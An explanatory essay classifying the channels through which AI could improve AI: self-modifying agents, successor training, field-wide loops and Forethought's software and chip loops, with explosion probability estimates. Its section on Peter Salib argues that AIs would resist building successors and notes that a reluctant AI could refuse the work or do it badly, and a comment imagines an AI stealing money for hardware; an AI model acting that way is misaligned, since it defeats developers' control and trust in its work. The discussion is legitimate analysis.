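# Classifying the channels through which AI could improve AI

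## What recursive self-improvement means and how AI systems are built

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps improve AI, and the improved AI then helps make the next improvement. For decades the idea was speculation about future machines. By 2026 AI systems were writing code and running experiments at the companies that build them, and the phrase was appearing in company reports and the news. People now use the term for quite different things, from a program that edits itself to a chip designer who works with an AI assistant. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of where the idea came from and how developers build AI systems.

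### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's phrase

The argument goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make.

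The argument doesn't justify "unquestionably", because even if each machine can design a better one, it doesn't establish how much better. Suppose the first machine gains 10 points on an ability scale, and each later machine gains four fifths as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total never passes 50. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the last, the total grows without limit. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why the explosion may not come. New ideas may get harder to find, or some other input, such as chips or data, may run short. For the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the open problem is how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

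Yudkowsky also made "recursive self-improvement" the usual name for the process. Yudkowsky used "recursive self-enhancement" in the opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and "recursive self-improvement" in the abstract of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). Cunningham and colleagues say the term's origin is unclear but think it plausible that Yudkowsky coined it.

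Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" narrowly, to mean an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Suppose a programmer gives an AI the ordinary programming job of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI uses the old method itself, it can switch to the new one and be a slightly better programmer on its next job. In his view, humans have improved their tools and invented science, but they have never rewritten the brain circuitry they use to invent things.

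Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the total return grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, growth depends on what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving an equation like this. Feeding the output back in also doesn't guarantee takeoff. A compiler, which translates and speeds up other programs, can optimise its own code, run perhaps 50% faster, and then have nothing left to improve. Yudkowsky expected real systems either to stall like the compiler or to improve explosively, with little in between. Hanson doubted that the loop was so new, since earlier kinds of growth had also opened up further channels for growth.

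The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) reached a much wider public in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces this to a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on how much of its software Claude now writes. The term's meaning has loosened as it has spread. Scribner (2026), in the news explainer *What "RSI" means*, defines RSI as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance, while the programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term when AI systems help to train their successors.

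### How developers build an AI system

Helping to train a successor is different from rewriting one's own algorithms. The shift from the second idea to the first has a lot to do with how the technology developed. In 2008, Yudkowsky pictured a program whose source code contains its way of thinking. Very little of a present-day model's ability is in code that anyone could read and edit. The ability is mostly in the weights, the billions or more numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and developers get good weights by training.

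Training needs chips and data. The usual unit of computing is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarises an international expert report. The data are mostly text, code and images that people made, but a growing amount is synthetic, meaning that other AI models produced it.

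The first stage is pretraining. The developer starts with roughly random weights and has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection. After each batch of predictions, the training program measures the error (the "loss") and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but isn't yet very useful as an assistant.

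In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower material: examples of good answers, human or automated ratings, and problems with checkable solutions, such as code that must pass a test. This changes the weights again. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months and that post-training improvements such as fine-tuning take much less time.

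After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the developer can copy them to as many machines as it can afford. A bare model takes in text or images and returns an answer. To turn it into an agent that can carry out a task over many steps, the developer adds a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. For example, in a coding agent, the control code passes a bug report to the model, the model writes a command, and the control code runs it and returns the result to the model. The model then writes another command, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass. Someone can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon, or have the agent do it, without changing the weights.

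Developers can also get better results from the same weights by using more computing power when the model runs. They can let it write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. Labs therefore have to divide their chips among several uses. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish training compute, compute that runs AI models for research, and experimental compute, which labs use to test ideas and which often takes a large part of the total.

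Sources draw the boundaries between these parts differently. The international expert report, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), counts giving a model more computing power among "post-training" techniques. Forethought lists post-training enhancements and ways to use runtime compute as separate items under software. If an agent learned to think longer before answering, the two documents would therefore put the same change in different categories.

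### Effective compute

Better algorithms and more chips can produce the same improvement in an AI system. If a new training method reaches a given level of ability with half the computing power, the developer gains as much as it would from doubling its computing power and keeping the old method. Effective compute measures both on one scale by adjusting computing power for the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In the simplest case, it is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

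| Situation | Computing power (units) | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Twice the computing | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Algorithms twice as efficient | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 2 | 40 |

Cunningham and colleagues examined how much computing it takes to train a model that matches the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They found that algorithmic progress had cut this amount by a factor of 700 by 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. Ten units of computing in 2026 would therefore count as 7,000 units at 2019 efficiency. Forethought estimated in 2025 that effective training compute, which counts both chips and algorithms, was doubling about every three months.

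The factor of 700 applies to one modest target on one measure. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a fuller accounting would also cover what models can do after pretraining, and the fact that some algorithmic gains depend on the scale of training. Effective compute is good for adding up progress from different sources, but it is less useful for classifying channels because the total can't show which source the progress came from. The two middle rows of the table, for example, both end at 20.

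### Channels, schemes and what people use them for

A channel is a route by which the work of AI systems raises the capability of the same or later AI systems. Examples include a model writing practice problems for the next model's training, or working on a chip layout if the chips end up training or running AI. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more computing. This case is harder because the effect passes through customers and investors, and an analyst has to decide whether such an indirect route still counts.

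A channel runs one way, and it becomes part of a feedback loop only when the improved system does some of the work for the next round. In 2008, Hanson described a way to diagram this. One type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second, and the arrows showing these relationships may form cycles. Each arrow corresponds to a channel and each cycle to a loop. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s, including the mouse and a working hypertext system, partly in order to build better tools. The team had a loop but never became radically productive before it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, so an analyst who finds a loop still knows very little about its strength.

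A classification scheme is a set of categories for channels and a rule for assigning cases to them. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains a small one, in which an AI can put its intelligence into more computing power, faster computers or better cognitive algorithms. Data has no obvious place in it, which now looks like a large gap. Even a sound scheme can be wrong for a particular job, because people want these schemes for different purposes.

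Forecasters need categories that behave differently over time. Forethought separates software, chip technology and chip production partly because their delays differ so much, from months for training a model to years for building a chip factory. A few borderline cases matter little to a forecast, provided the large quantities are in the right category.

Someone organising research papers needs different categories from someone making a forecast. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys types of self-improving software, with definitions and a literature review. Forethought's three categories would be close to useless for a survey like that, since every paper would fall under software. A survey of self-improving software is also a poor basis for a forecast, because it leaves out chip factories, which may matter to the forecast.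 The number of papers in a category measures researchers' attention, which can be a poor guide to where progress comes from.

Rules are the most demanding use, because a company policy or law needs a threshold that outsiders can check and that a company can't avoid by describing the same work differently. For example, a rule might apply once AI does most of a company's research. Scribner reports Anthropic's own figures from September 2026, which show AI leading about 26% of the company's research and development work and collaborating on 90%. Anthropic would be far past the threshold if collaboration counted, but well short of it if AI had to lead the work. Whoever writes the rule has to choose one of these measures, while a forecaster can use both in a model.

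Cunningham and colleagues' preferred concept would cause a different problem. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stopped growing. That is a sensible question for a forecaster, but an inspector can't observe the answer while those inputs are still growing and has to infer it from a model. Some of the most important numbers in that model, including the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the labs, are among the biggest unknowns on the paper's list.

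### The questions in order

Suppose a coding agent rewrites part of a lab's training software to run 10% faster, and the lab trains its next model with the new version. Someone classifying this case can ask six questions. A description of what changed is enough to answer the early ones, but the later ones require evidence about what happened afterward.

1. What does the work improve: the system that did it, a successor, or the field as a whole? Here it is a successor. The agent itself is exactly as capable as before.
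2. Through which input does the improvement come? Software, since the chips are the same.
3. Which component changes? The training code does. The agent's own weights and scaffold do not, which separates this case from an agent that edits its own prompts.
4. Through which loop could the gain come back? The lab might get a better model for the same money, and that model might find the next speed-up. The classifier has to trace each link, because the lab could also just pocket the savings.
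5. How much of the work did AI do? Perhaps an engineer chose the target and checked the result, or perhaps the agent found the slow code unprompted.
6. Is the result recursive? One faster training run doesn't settle it. The answer depends on whether the new model contributes to a further improvement, and on how much human help the chosen definition allows.

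## Identify what is improved: one system, its successor or the whole field

People use the phrase "AI improving itself" for improvements to different things. Suppose an AI coding agent finds a faster way to search large files. It could add the method to its own tools, which would make the agent better at its next job. Its developer could instead put the method into the software that trains the next model, which would help that model but leave the agent unchanged. Or the developer could publish the method, which would speed up agents and training runs at other companies.

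| Target | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One system | The running system: its weights, scaffold or stored notes | An agent rewrites its own file-editing tool |
| Successor | A newly trained model takes over from the running one | A model writes training code for its replacement |
| Field | Many systems, often at different companies, improve one another | One company's agent speeds up a public code library, and other companies train their models with it |

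These targets differ in where the gain appears. The running system is the easiest to check, by comparing its results on the same tasks before and after the work. If it is no better, the gain may have gone into a newly trained model that replaces it. If the gain appears in systems that other teams or companies build, the target is the field. One piece of work can have several targets, as the file-search method would if the developer did all three things with it. In that case, it's best to classify each route separately, because they take different amounts of time and different people control them.

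### A system that changes itself

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes self-change in its purest form. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, which needn't be very good, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a list of axioms, which are formal statements about how its hardware works, what its initial code is, what it knows about its surroundings and what counts as success. Success is a number called utility. In Schmidhuber's standard version, utility at time *t* is the total reward the machine can expect from then until the end of its life at time *T*:

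*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step and E means the expected value. The proof searcher works through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs, looking for a proof that carrying out the paired rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

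Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 steps and earns one unit of reward every 10 steps. A rewrite of its code would double the rate to one unit every 5 steps, but installing it takes 100 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. At step 200, the machine would earn 80 more units if it kept its current code and 140 if it switched, so switching is better. At step 950, it would earn 5 more units if it kept its current code and none if it switched, because the run would end before the installation did.

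The comparison is stricter than this example suggests, because the value of leaving the code alone includes any better rewrites the machine would find by searching longer. A proof that the machine should switch now therefore also shows that it shouldn't wait for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that, given the machine's axioms and resources, it can't get stuck with a change that looks good only in the short term.

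The proofs are hard to find. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power has to skip some good rewrites. A real machine must also skip every rewrite whose value it can't prove with the time and memory it has.

A program can change its own code without getting better at anything. Yampolskiy calls this self-modification, and a computer virus does it when it rewrites itself so that antivirus software won't recognise it. In self-improvement, the changes make the program better, for instance when it tunes its own settings to score higher on a measure of success. These gains usually shrink once the program has found the easy ones, and its basic method stays the same. Recursive self-improvement requires a system that also gets better at improving itself and could replace its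 whole method several times. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

Each level needs different evidence. A log of code edits is enough to show self-modification. Showing self-improvement requires comparing performance before and after. Showing recursive self-improvement requires comparing the old and new versions at making improvements, which is a harder experiment to run. Yampolskiy also excludes a system that only buys more memory, since that makes it no better at improving itself, though engineering a faster kind of memory would count.

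*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the self-rewriting but drops the requirement for a proof. The researchers point out that a tool for running tests might help a coding agent or confuse it, and that in practice nobody can prove in advance which will happen. Their system tries the change and measures the result.

The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round it picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent. The system then gives the new agent a coding test. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still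 edit code, and discards it otherwise.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from fairly mundane changes. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace one piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best.

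Zhang and colleagues also tested two cut-down versions of the system, and the full system beat both. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the agent making the changes never improved. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, and a bad change made later progress harder. The version with the fixed original agent is the most relevant to Yampolskiy's third level, because it isolates the benefit of having an improved agent make the next round of changes. It also gives some support to the design's assumption that an agent that is better at coding tests is better at rewriting itself.

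The model's weights stayed frozen, so every gain came from the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits how much changes to the scaffold can achieve, and they leave a system that rewrites its own training script for future work. Their system also couldn't change the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive. Some other systems are less restricted. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it is working.

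In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that improved was the scaffold, the code around a replaceable model. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed that code, but the agents took the tests with OpenAI's o3-mini as their model. Old agents also stayed in the archive alongside their improved offspring. The case still belongs under "one system" because nobody trained a new model, but Claude did not improve itself.

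A coding agent can write much of the software that trains its replacement while its own code stays the same. Looking only for systems that modify themselves would therefore miss a lot.

### A model that builds its successor

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean that an AI system is capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic says AI has not reached this point and may never reach it. Claude now writes most of the company's code, but it is still much weaker than people at choosing goals.

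This definition covers different cases from Yampolskiy's. The Darwin Gödel Machine never trains a model, so it does not meet the definition. A model that designed and trained a better one would meet it, even if the older model did not change.

The "self" in "self-improvement" sounds wrong when a model helps train a better successor, because the older model doesn't itself improve. The successor may start from fresh weights and behave quite differently, and the older model may keep running alongside it for months.

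Writers have treated the "self" in "self-improvement" in several ways. Yampolskiy asked what "self" could refer to once a program had replaced most of its source code, and suggested the term "recursive source-code improvement" instead. That term fits current models poorly, because their ability is mostly in their weights. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the improvement process feeds back into itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is and suggests that drawing a system's boundary carefully helps people understand what it can do.

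It helps to say what persists from one round of improvement to the next. Between one Claude model and the next, the weights may not persist, but the company, the product name and much of the training software do. If Claude speeds up work on its successor, Anthropic's development process is improving with the help of its own products. "Claude is improving itself" could mean this, or the very different claim that a running copy is changing its own weights.

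Further training of an existing model falls between changing the running system and building its successor, because the weights change but start from the old ones. A workable rule is to classify it by the weights the training started from. If the developer continues training the model that did the work and puts it back in the same job, the running system has changed. If the developer starts from scratch or from another model, the result is a successor. Companies don't always publish which weights they started from, and then the classification has to stay open.

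A model can also contribute to a successor without designing anything. *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024) discusses synthetic data as an example. A model too weak to do original computer science might still write text that the next model needs for training. The system being improved is the successor, but Anthropic's definition would exclude this case because people do the designing. Willison's looser definition would include it because it only requires AI systems to help train their successors.

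### Whether an AI would want a successor

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a capable AI that planned well in pursuit of a goal would have the same reasons as people to treat a more capable one as a threat. Many accounts of AI risk instead assume that an AI able to improve AI would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

The argument depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intends. If an existing system that makes paper clips (AI1) builds an improved system (AI2) to collect steel, AI2 may take apart the machines that AI1 runs on. Giving AI2 the same goal as AI1 may not help, because if each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, AI2 is a stronger competitor.

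AI1 could tie both systems to a shared score, or retrain itself so that there is only one AI. Salib thinks AI1 would still have a problem, because AI systems often learn goals that differ from the score their developers train them on. In one experiment, an AI earned reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. Researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, and it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

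In the same way, AI1 might have learned to value bending metal into paper clips, and AI2 might discover that casting them is more efficient. AI2 would score better but fail by AI1's standards. AI1 couldn't copy its real goals into AI2, because training spreads them across billions of weights, and nobody knew how to read them when Salib wrote.

Salib sees little difference between an AI building a successor and retraining itself, since either could produce an AI with the wrong goals. Exact copies could also pose a risk, because an AI whose goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends would compete with its own copies. Salib regards faster hardware as a fairly low-risk improvement, but it might require a new chip factory, which people would probably notice, and a large change in speed could also alter an AI's priorities.

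Salib's argument is much stronger for new training than for changes to a scaffold. A better file-editing tool, like the one the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote, leaves the weights unchanged and seems unlikely to turn an AI against its earlier version.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving AI also depends on its abilities. Salib considers three: improving AI, recognising that an improved AI could be a threat, and aligning an improved AI. These could arrive in six orders, but the result mostly depends on whether the AI recognises the threat before or after it solves alignment. An AI that recognises the threat first will pause until it has solved alignment, while one that can already align its successors never has a reason to stop.

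Salib expects AIs to recognise the threat before they solve alignment, because it's hard to solve alignment without understanding what could go wrong. Progress should then level off for a time at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition might still push AIs to improve themselves against their own interests, as it may be pushing people to act against theirs, but Salib thinks AIs would find it easier than people do to cooperate and avoid this.

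One answer is that an AI doesn't have to align a vastly smarter system all at once. The AI risk essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation only has to align a slightly more capable successor, which then does the same for the next. AIs might also interpret other AIs better than people can, since they may "think" in similar ways. If that is right, Salib's pause could be short.

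Small steps don't remove the problem, because errors can accumulate. As a rough illustration, if each generation kept 98% of its predecessor's values, only about 36% of the original values would be left after 50 generations. An AI that cared about the distant result might still refuse to take the first step.

A more basic limit is that Salib's argument is about AIs that can choose whether to build a successor. At present, people at AI companies decide when to train a new model, and they tell the current one to help. A reluctant AI could slow this down only by refusing the work or doing it badly. The argument is therefore a poor reason to expect less work on successors now, though it could matter a great deal if AI systems came to make these decisions themselves.

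### Many systems that improve one another

The cases so far involve a single AI that changes itself or builds its replacement. Eric Drexler's *Reframing superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from AI development as a whole. It describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform certain tasks, whereas earlier work usually pictured a single mind with goals. AI research and development also consists of tasks, which these services can gradually take over. As they do, AI technology improves faster, and the improvement can become recursive without happening inside any one system.

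*Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex review of Drexler's report, says that several different services would probably help with different parts of AI research, and that the services would not improve themselves. Suppose one service cleans training data and another tests new models. The tester finds mistakes that lead engineers to fix the data cleaner. The cleaner data then go into a new model, and the tester switches to that model and finds more mistakes. This creates a loop between the two services, although neither has edited itself and neither could build an AI alone.

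Drexler's picture only partly fits today's AI. The 2019 review cited Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as separate AIs for separate jobs. Today one general model often does many jobs. At Anthropic, Claude writes code and an automated Claude reviewer checks it for bugs. This resembles Drexler's division of labour, except that the same model, or a closely related one, may provide several of the services. Whether that is one system or many depends on whether the analyst counts models or roles, and anyone classifying these channels should state which they count.

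Genewein and colleagues make room for both pictures. They are interested in the move from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is more capable than large organisations of people. They describe four pathways:

- scaling up computing power, models and data
- new algorithms that break with current methods
- groups of AI agents that become superintelligent together
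- recursive improvement

The pathways can run in parallel, and progress on one can help the others. But they are routes to superintelligence, and not all of them are channels through which AI improves AI. For example, people could build bigger data centres and train bigger models without help from AI.

The pathway for groups covers examples such as fully automated companies and markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Genewein and colleagues cite Drexler for the idea that such groups could emerge from markets for AI services. They keep groups separate from recursive improvement, although recursive improvement can happen in one system or many. They define it as AI helping with AI research and development, which leads to better AI that can help more, and they describe three types.

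Genetic improvement works through code and designs, including chip designs. Memetic improvement works through anything an AI produces that saves effort later, such as software tools, proofs, notes or written reasoning. Cooperative improvement works through division of labour. Agents specialise, which frees up resources for the group to invest in growth and further specialisation. Among humans, for example, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food.

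The two pathways are closest in the cooperative type. A group that grows from 100 agents to 200 gets more done, minus the extra effort spent on coordination, but it gains only once. Suppose instead that the original 100 agents specialise, so that 80 of them can do all the work. The other 20 can take on new specialities that make the group more efficient again, which frees more agents for the next round. Genewein and colleagues count the second case as recursive improvement because the gains compound. They don't know how much it will matter for AI, since today's groups of agents often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

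The number of systems is a separate question from whether gains compound. The memetic type can also apply to any of the three targets. If an agent saves notes and consults them on its next job, the running system improves. If the developer trains a new model on the notes, the successor improves. If the developer publishes them, other companies can use them too. An analyst who knows only that a case is "memetic" still has to find out who used the output.

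Separating groups of agents from recursive improvement can easily mislead. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) restates the four pathways, placing the Darwin Gödel Machine under recursive self-improvement and Drexler under coordination among agents. But Drexler also described recursive improvement, spread across many services. *Grounded Scaling* also describes recursive self-improvement as models modifying their own training process, data or architecture. The Darwin Gödel Machine's weights are frozen, so it fits that description only if "architecture" includes the scaffold.

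Treating the whole field as the target includes progress spread across many groups, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. The Darwin Gödel Machine looks like a single system, yet it is an example of this. Zhang and colleagues worked at a university, a research institute and the company Sakana AI. Their agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and other people wrote the benchmarks that guided the search. The team then put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they had not used in the search, into the best agent's scaffold. It solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. They released the code, so other developers can try the same with their own models.

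When this case is treated as a single system, responsibility is fairly easy to assign because the archive records which agent made which change, so the researchers can trace a problem to its source. There is no such record once other developers start to copy and adapt the code. If one of them used it to train a dangerous model, blaming "the field" would be useless, and blaming only Zhang and colleagues would ignore everyone who made a decision after them.

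Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) face a similar trade-off in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, their work on catastrophic risk. They argue that the behaviour of a single rogue AI can't represent every way harm could come about. Another route they mention is fragmented responsibility, where harm results from choices by several organisations.

A field-level classification should therefore name the organisation at each step. In the file-search example, one developer chose to publish the method, and a dozen other companies each chose to train with it. The developer can be held responsible for the release, and each company for its own models.

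## Sort by input: software, chip technology and chip production

After identifying which system is improving, the next step is to identify what is improving it. A lab can get a stronger model from a better training method, from better chips or from more of the same chips. AI could help with any of these, but it would do different people's work in each case, and the gains could take from days to years to arrive.

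### Algorithms, content and hardware

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an earlier division of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people, or the system itself, put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement, unless the system has become harder to improve in the meantime.

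Bostrom considers the recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, of algorithms, content and hardware separately. The recalcitrance of algorithms is hard to judge, but it could be very low if a project lacked only one key insight. Content is what the system knows. An AI that had just reached human level might read the whole internet in a short time and become much more capable. Hardware could also be easy to improve, because a project with a working system can often buy more machines.

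Commenters in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group discussion of the book *Superintelligence*, doubted that content and hardware would give an AI a sudden boost. They thought an AI able to learn from the whole internet would probably have read most of it while gaining that ability. If hardware was cheap and useful, the AI's developer would probably be using a lot of it already. One commenter replied that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more hardware, but thought this would matter more for an AI built by a few people in a basement than for one built by a large government project.

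The commenters seem right about content, because pretraining already uses enormous amounts of internet text, leaving little for a later, more capable system to discover. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that after 2028, new text will probably appear too slowly to keep AI improving even at its present pace.

Bostrom's division includes data, which Yudkowsky's 2013 list omits. But its "hardware" category covers chip design, chip manufacturing and a lab's purchasing, and AI might take over these kinds of work decades apart.

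### The three loops

Forethought's scheme, which Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill published in March 2025, groups algorithms and content as software and splits hardware into chip quality and chip quantity. This gives three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data, post-training and anything else that doesn't involve computing hardware. The main example is an AI lab where AI does all the research and engineering. The AI develops better algorithms, which produce better models, which find still better algorithms.

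In the chip technology loop, AI improves the chips. AI does all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits onto silicon. The same number of factories then produces more computing power. This is used to train and run better AI, which does more chip research.

In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. In the full version, robots mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and run the factories. The extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots.

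| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI labs | About 3 months to train a new leading model, and much less for post-training |
| Chip technology | Research and design at semiconductor companies | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print a stock of chips |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, construction and factory work | Years to build new factories |

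New chip technology takes time to affect the world's computing power, because a factory can start printing a new design within weeks but the first few chips make little difference. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Forethought roughly estimates that it takes 12 months to print as many chips as already exist. Revenue is an imperfect measure of chip production because it also changes with prices. A lab that wanted the new chips for one large training run might not have to wait as long, since that run could get a bigger share of them.

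Forethought expects AI to take over the work in these loops in the order the table lists them. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI labs can watch their own staff do it and generate the data needed to automate it. Chip research involves more varied tasks, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Much of the knowledge also passes from master to apprentice at companies other than the AI labs. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

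The change will probably be gradual within each loop as well. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* points out that AI won't take over every task in a loop at once. A lab might have AI writing all its code while people still choose the experiments, so "automated" in this scheme refers to the end of a long process.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

Any combination of loops could in principle drive an intelligence explosion, but Forethought thinks three are especially plausible:

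- In a software explosion, AI-driven improvements in software are enough for rapid, accelerating progress.
- In an AI-technology explosion, progress also needs AI-driven improvements in chip technology. AI is still doing only cognitive work.
- In a full-stack explosion, progress needs all three loops, including the physical work of making chips.

Each kind of explosion includes the loops of the one before, because the earlier loops probably keep running. Even if software had stopped improving, a new chip design would give programmers, human or AI, something new to optimise for. All three explosions could happen in turn, or only one or two, or none, so a weak software loop doesn't rule out a later explosion.

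Forethought says that an AI-technology explosion would be less sudden than a software explosion. If software is enough, progress can take off within the time it takes to train a few models. If it isn't, progress has to wait for new chips. Forethought is comparing these two cases, so its claim is consistent with the fact that adding a second loop can only make progress faster.

The three kinds also differ in who would control them, which is much of why the scheme is useful for policy. Whoever owns the most AI chips and has the best algorithms would control a software explosion. Most AI computing power and most leading developers are in the US, so Forethought expects a software explosion to happen there, possibly inside one company that pulls far ahead of the rest.

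An AI-technology explosion would spread power more widely. The owners of chips and algorithms would still control it directly, but they would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, who could slow it down. A full-stack explosion would also depend on mining, construction and energy. That would favour countries that have permissive rules and can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, according to Forethought.

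These claims describe who owns what today. They would remain fairly accurate during a software explosion lasting a few months, since nobody could build a rival chip industry in that time. They are a weaker guide to a full-stack explosion, which would start later and take years.

### The chances of acceleration

Forethought gives rough estimates for each loop and each explosion. Its estimate of software's room for growth is 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the original papers and 12 in the current web text.

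| | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software loop alone | about 50% | 12–13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology loop alone | about 65% | 6 |
| Chip production loop alone | about 80% | 5 |
| Software explosion | about 50% | 12–13 |
| AI-technology explosion | about 75% | 18–19 |
| Full-stack explosion | about 90% | 23–24 |

Each percentage is the estimated chance that progress would keep speeding up once AI has fully automated a loop, assuming regulation, conflict and other human obstacles don't interfere. Speeding up here means that each jump as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes less time than the last. Forethought says the real chances are lower, because such obstacles may well interfere.

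The 50% for software assumes that AI automates the research. It also excludes a case that Forethought would still call an explosion, in which AI makes progress much faster once and the speed then levels off. It is therefore not the overall probability of a software explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) look at speed and size instead. They put about 60% on the software explosion fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

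The percentages rest on a test that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain with an example in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* Suppose 200 units of accumulated input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in. That adds 2 units, or 1%, to the input. Once the input has reached 400, output has to reach 40 to keep growth at 1%. If output reaches 50, the same tenth adds 5 units, and growth rises to 1.25%. If output reaches only 30, growth falls to 0.75%.

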